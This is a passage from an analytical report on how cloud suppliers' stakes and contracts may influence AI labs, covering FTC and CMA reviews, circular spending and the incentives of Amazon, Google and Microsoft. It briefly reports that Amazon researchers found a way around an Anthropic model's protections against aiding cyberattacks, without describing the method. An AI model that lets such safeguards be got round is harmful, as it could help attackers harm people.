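The FTC study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Its staff found that the cloud companies held significant equity in the labs, received some of their revenue, and had various rights to be consulted or given preferential treatment. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff called this "circular spending" and said it could reduce an investor's potential loss. For example, if a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $4 billion of that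 on the company's services at a 30% profit margin, the company gets $1.2 billion back even if the lab fails.

In their report, the Federal Trade Commission's staff identified several possible problems with the partnerships, including the cost of changing suppliers and the risk that rival labs would struggle to get computing power. They didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, agreed with only part of the report. Ferguson became the agency's chair three days after it came out, which may help explain why the report led to no public case against the partnerships.

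Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at the same partnerships to decide whether they counted as mergers. It closed all its cases, for different reasons.

| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024 | It counted as a merger but wasn't likely to harm competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK business was too small for the merger rules to apply |
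| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google hadn't gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence but hadn't gained control |

Material influence is the lowest level of control that British merger law recognizes. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, although Microsoft couldn't vote for any directors. The CMA closed the case because Microsoft hadn't moved up to a higher level of control, so there was no new merger to review. This is the clearest official finding that a supplier can gain influence over a lab without votes. The Google decision shows that a supplier can invest billions without gaining material influence.

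The industry has changed considerably since these decisions. Google had committed about $2.5 billion to Anthropic when the CMA studied their partnership, and more than ten times as much by 2026. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, meanwhile, has weakened. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began its study, said during the week of Anthropic's listing that the suppliers' stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

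The FTC has since taken a new interest in the labs, apparently for another reason. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sought testimony from Anthropic's executives in October 2026.

Competition regulators also have a narrower concern than a mission-aligned investor would, which is whether customers will have fewer choices or pay more. If all three cloud companies competed fairly to sell Anthropic as much computing power as possible, a regulator might be satisfied, but an investor who thought the lab was growing too fast would not be.

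### Why suppliers may hold back

A supplier that owns shares in a lab would lose money by damaging it, so slowing deliveries to win a small dispute could cost the supplier more than the dispute was worth. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the listing price, and Google's were worth about $147 billion. Between January and September 2026, Amazon's private holdings gained $62.9 billion, mostly from Anthropic.

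Suppliers also need Anthropic's business. On the minimum figures, Google can expect about $16.6 billion a year from Anthropic and Amazon about $11 billion. Anthropic has promised $276.2 billion to three cloud companies, none of which has more than half of the total. In 2026, Anthropic described its models as the only leading ones available on all three of the largest clouds, so a cloud company that stopped selling them would lose some customers to a rival.

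However, Amazon has also invested in OpenAI, so a setback at either lab would hurt Amazon less than it would hurt that lab's founders. This makes it easier for Amazon to take a hard line with either lab, as Weiss's argument about investors with many other stakes predicts.

Investors with non-voting shares may still have asked for something else in return. Lichtenberg compares Amazon's and Google's stakes with the one Microsoft bought when it helped rescue Apple in 1997. Microsoft paid $150 million for non-voting shares. It didn't need votes to get what it wanted, because Apple agreed in the same deal to make Microsoft's web browser the default on its computers. Microsoft also promised to keep making Office for them.

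### When suppliers have used their position

Suppliers could use their contract rights to put pressure on Anthropic, but as Zinner points out, the contracts don't show that any supplier has done so. Public evidence of suppliers affecting a lab's decisions is rare, and most of it concerns Microsoft.

Microsoft's clearest use of contract rights came in 2025, when OpenAI needed its agreement to restructure. The talks produced Microsoft's new stake, the extended license and the cloud purchases. Microsoft bargained hard, but mainly for money and technology. Its offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 had a more direct effect on who ran the lab, and that offer depended more on wealth and spare computers than on contract rights.

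A smaller incident is better evidence that a distributor can weaken safety checks. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board that was supposed to approve major releases. In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have been pressured to approve anything. Once Microsoft had the model, it could put it in its own product, and no vote at OpenAI would have stopped that.

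In June 2026, Amazon set off a much larger dispute by raising a safety concern. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way around the protections against helping with cyberattacks in Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released on June 9. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

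On June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act and then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew the models until July 1. An investor with no votes had helped start a process that took the models off the market for more than two weeks.

Amazon was already one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and sold Anthropic's models, so Jassy had financial reasons to keep quiet. According to people familiar with Amazon, he also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. The simplest explanation is that Jassy thought the flaw was dangerous and didn't expect the government to react so strongly, though those people may want to make Amazon look good, and Amazon sells competing models. His access to officials mattered more than anything in Amazon's contracts, since few outside researchers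 who found the same flaw could have discussed it with the treasury secretary the same day.

This episode suggests that suppliers don't always push labs to take more risks. A cloud company can suffer if a model it sells helps criminals attack its customers, so its interests may sometimes favor caution. This is more likely when the harm would fall on the supplier or its customers than on people who use neither the supplier's products nor the lab's.

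### What pressure would look like

Pressure to spend more is the easiest kind to look for, because suppliers gain directly from the spending. The April 2026 announcement of Amazon's new investments in Anthropic also included Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. But Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted more anyway. It would be better evidence of pressure if an investor required a lab to order capacity the lab didn't expect to use.

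**Product terms** can reduce a lab's profits without affecting its mission. Exclusive sales and high fees mostly determine how the lab and the cloud company divide the money. Product terms matter for the mission if a distributor can choose which safeguards customers get, or can release a model before the lab has finished testing it, as happened in India.

Pressure to release products faster would be harder to detect. A supplier could tell a lab that the lab's next payment depended on launching a product by June, but a revenue target might have the same effect without mentioning a date. Repeated model launches just before a lab's funding targets fell due would be suspicious, though competition between labs also produces tight schedules. So far there is no public record of a cloud or chip company demanding an earlier release.

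Mission-aligned investors should fear most that dependence on suppliers will make a lab less cautious. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, when it depended heavily on its suppliers, but there is no sign that any of them asked for the change. A clearer test would come if Anthropic wanted to hold back a model that Amazon or Google had already promised to customers. If Anthropic then released the model with fewer safeguards than its own policy called for, and its messages with the supplier showed that the promise was the reason, there would be much stronger support for the view that dependence gives suppliers influence.

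A lab could reduce the risk by insisting that its funding deadlines be extended by the length of any delay for safety reasons. An investor that expected few delays would give up very little by agreeing, and an early backer could reasonably ask for the clause while the lab was still choosing its suppliers. Anthropic may already have such a clause in its contract with Google, but its other shareholders can't easily check because so many of the terms are blacked out.
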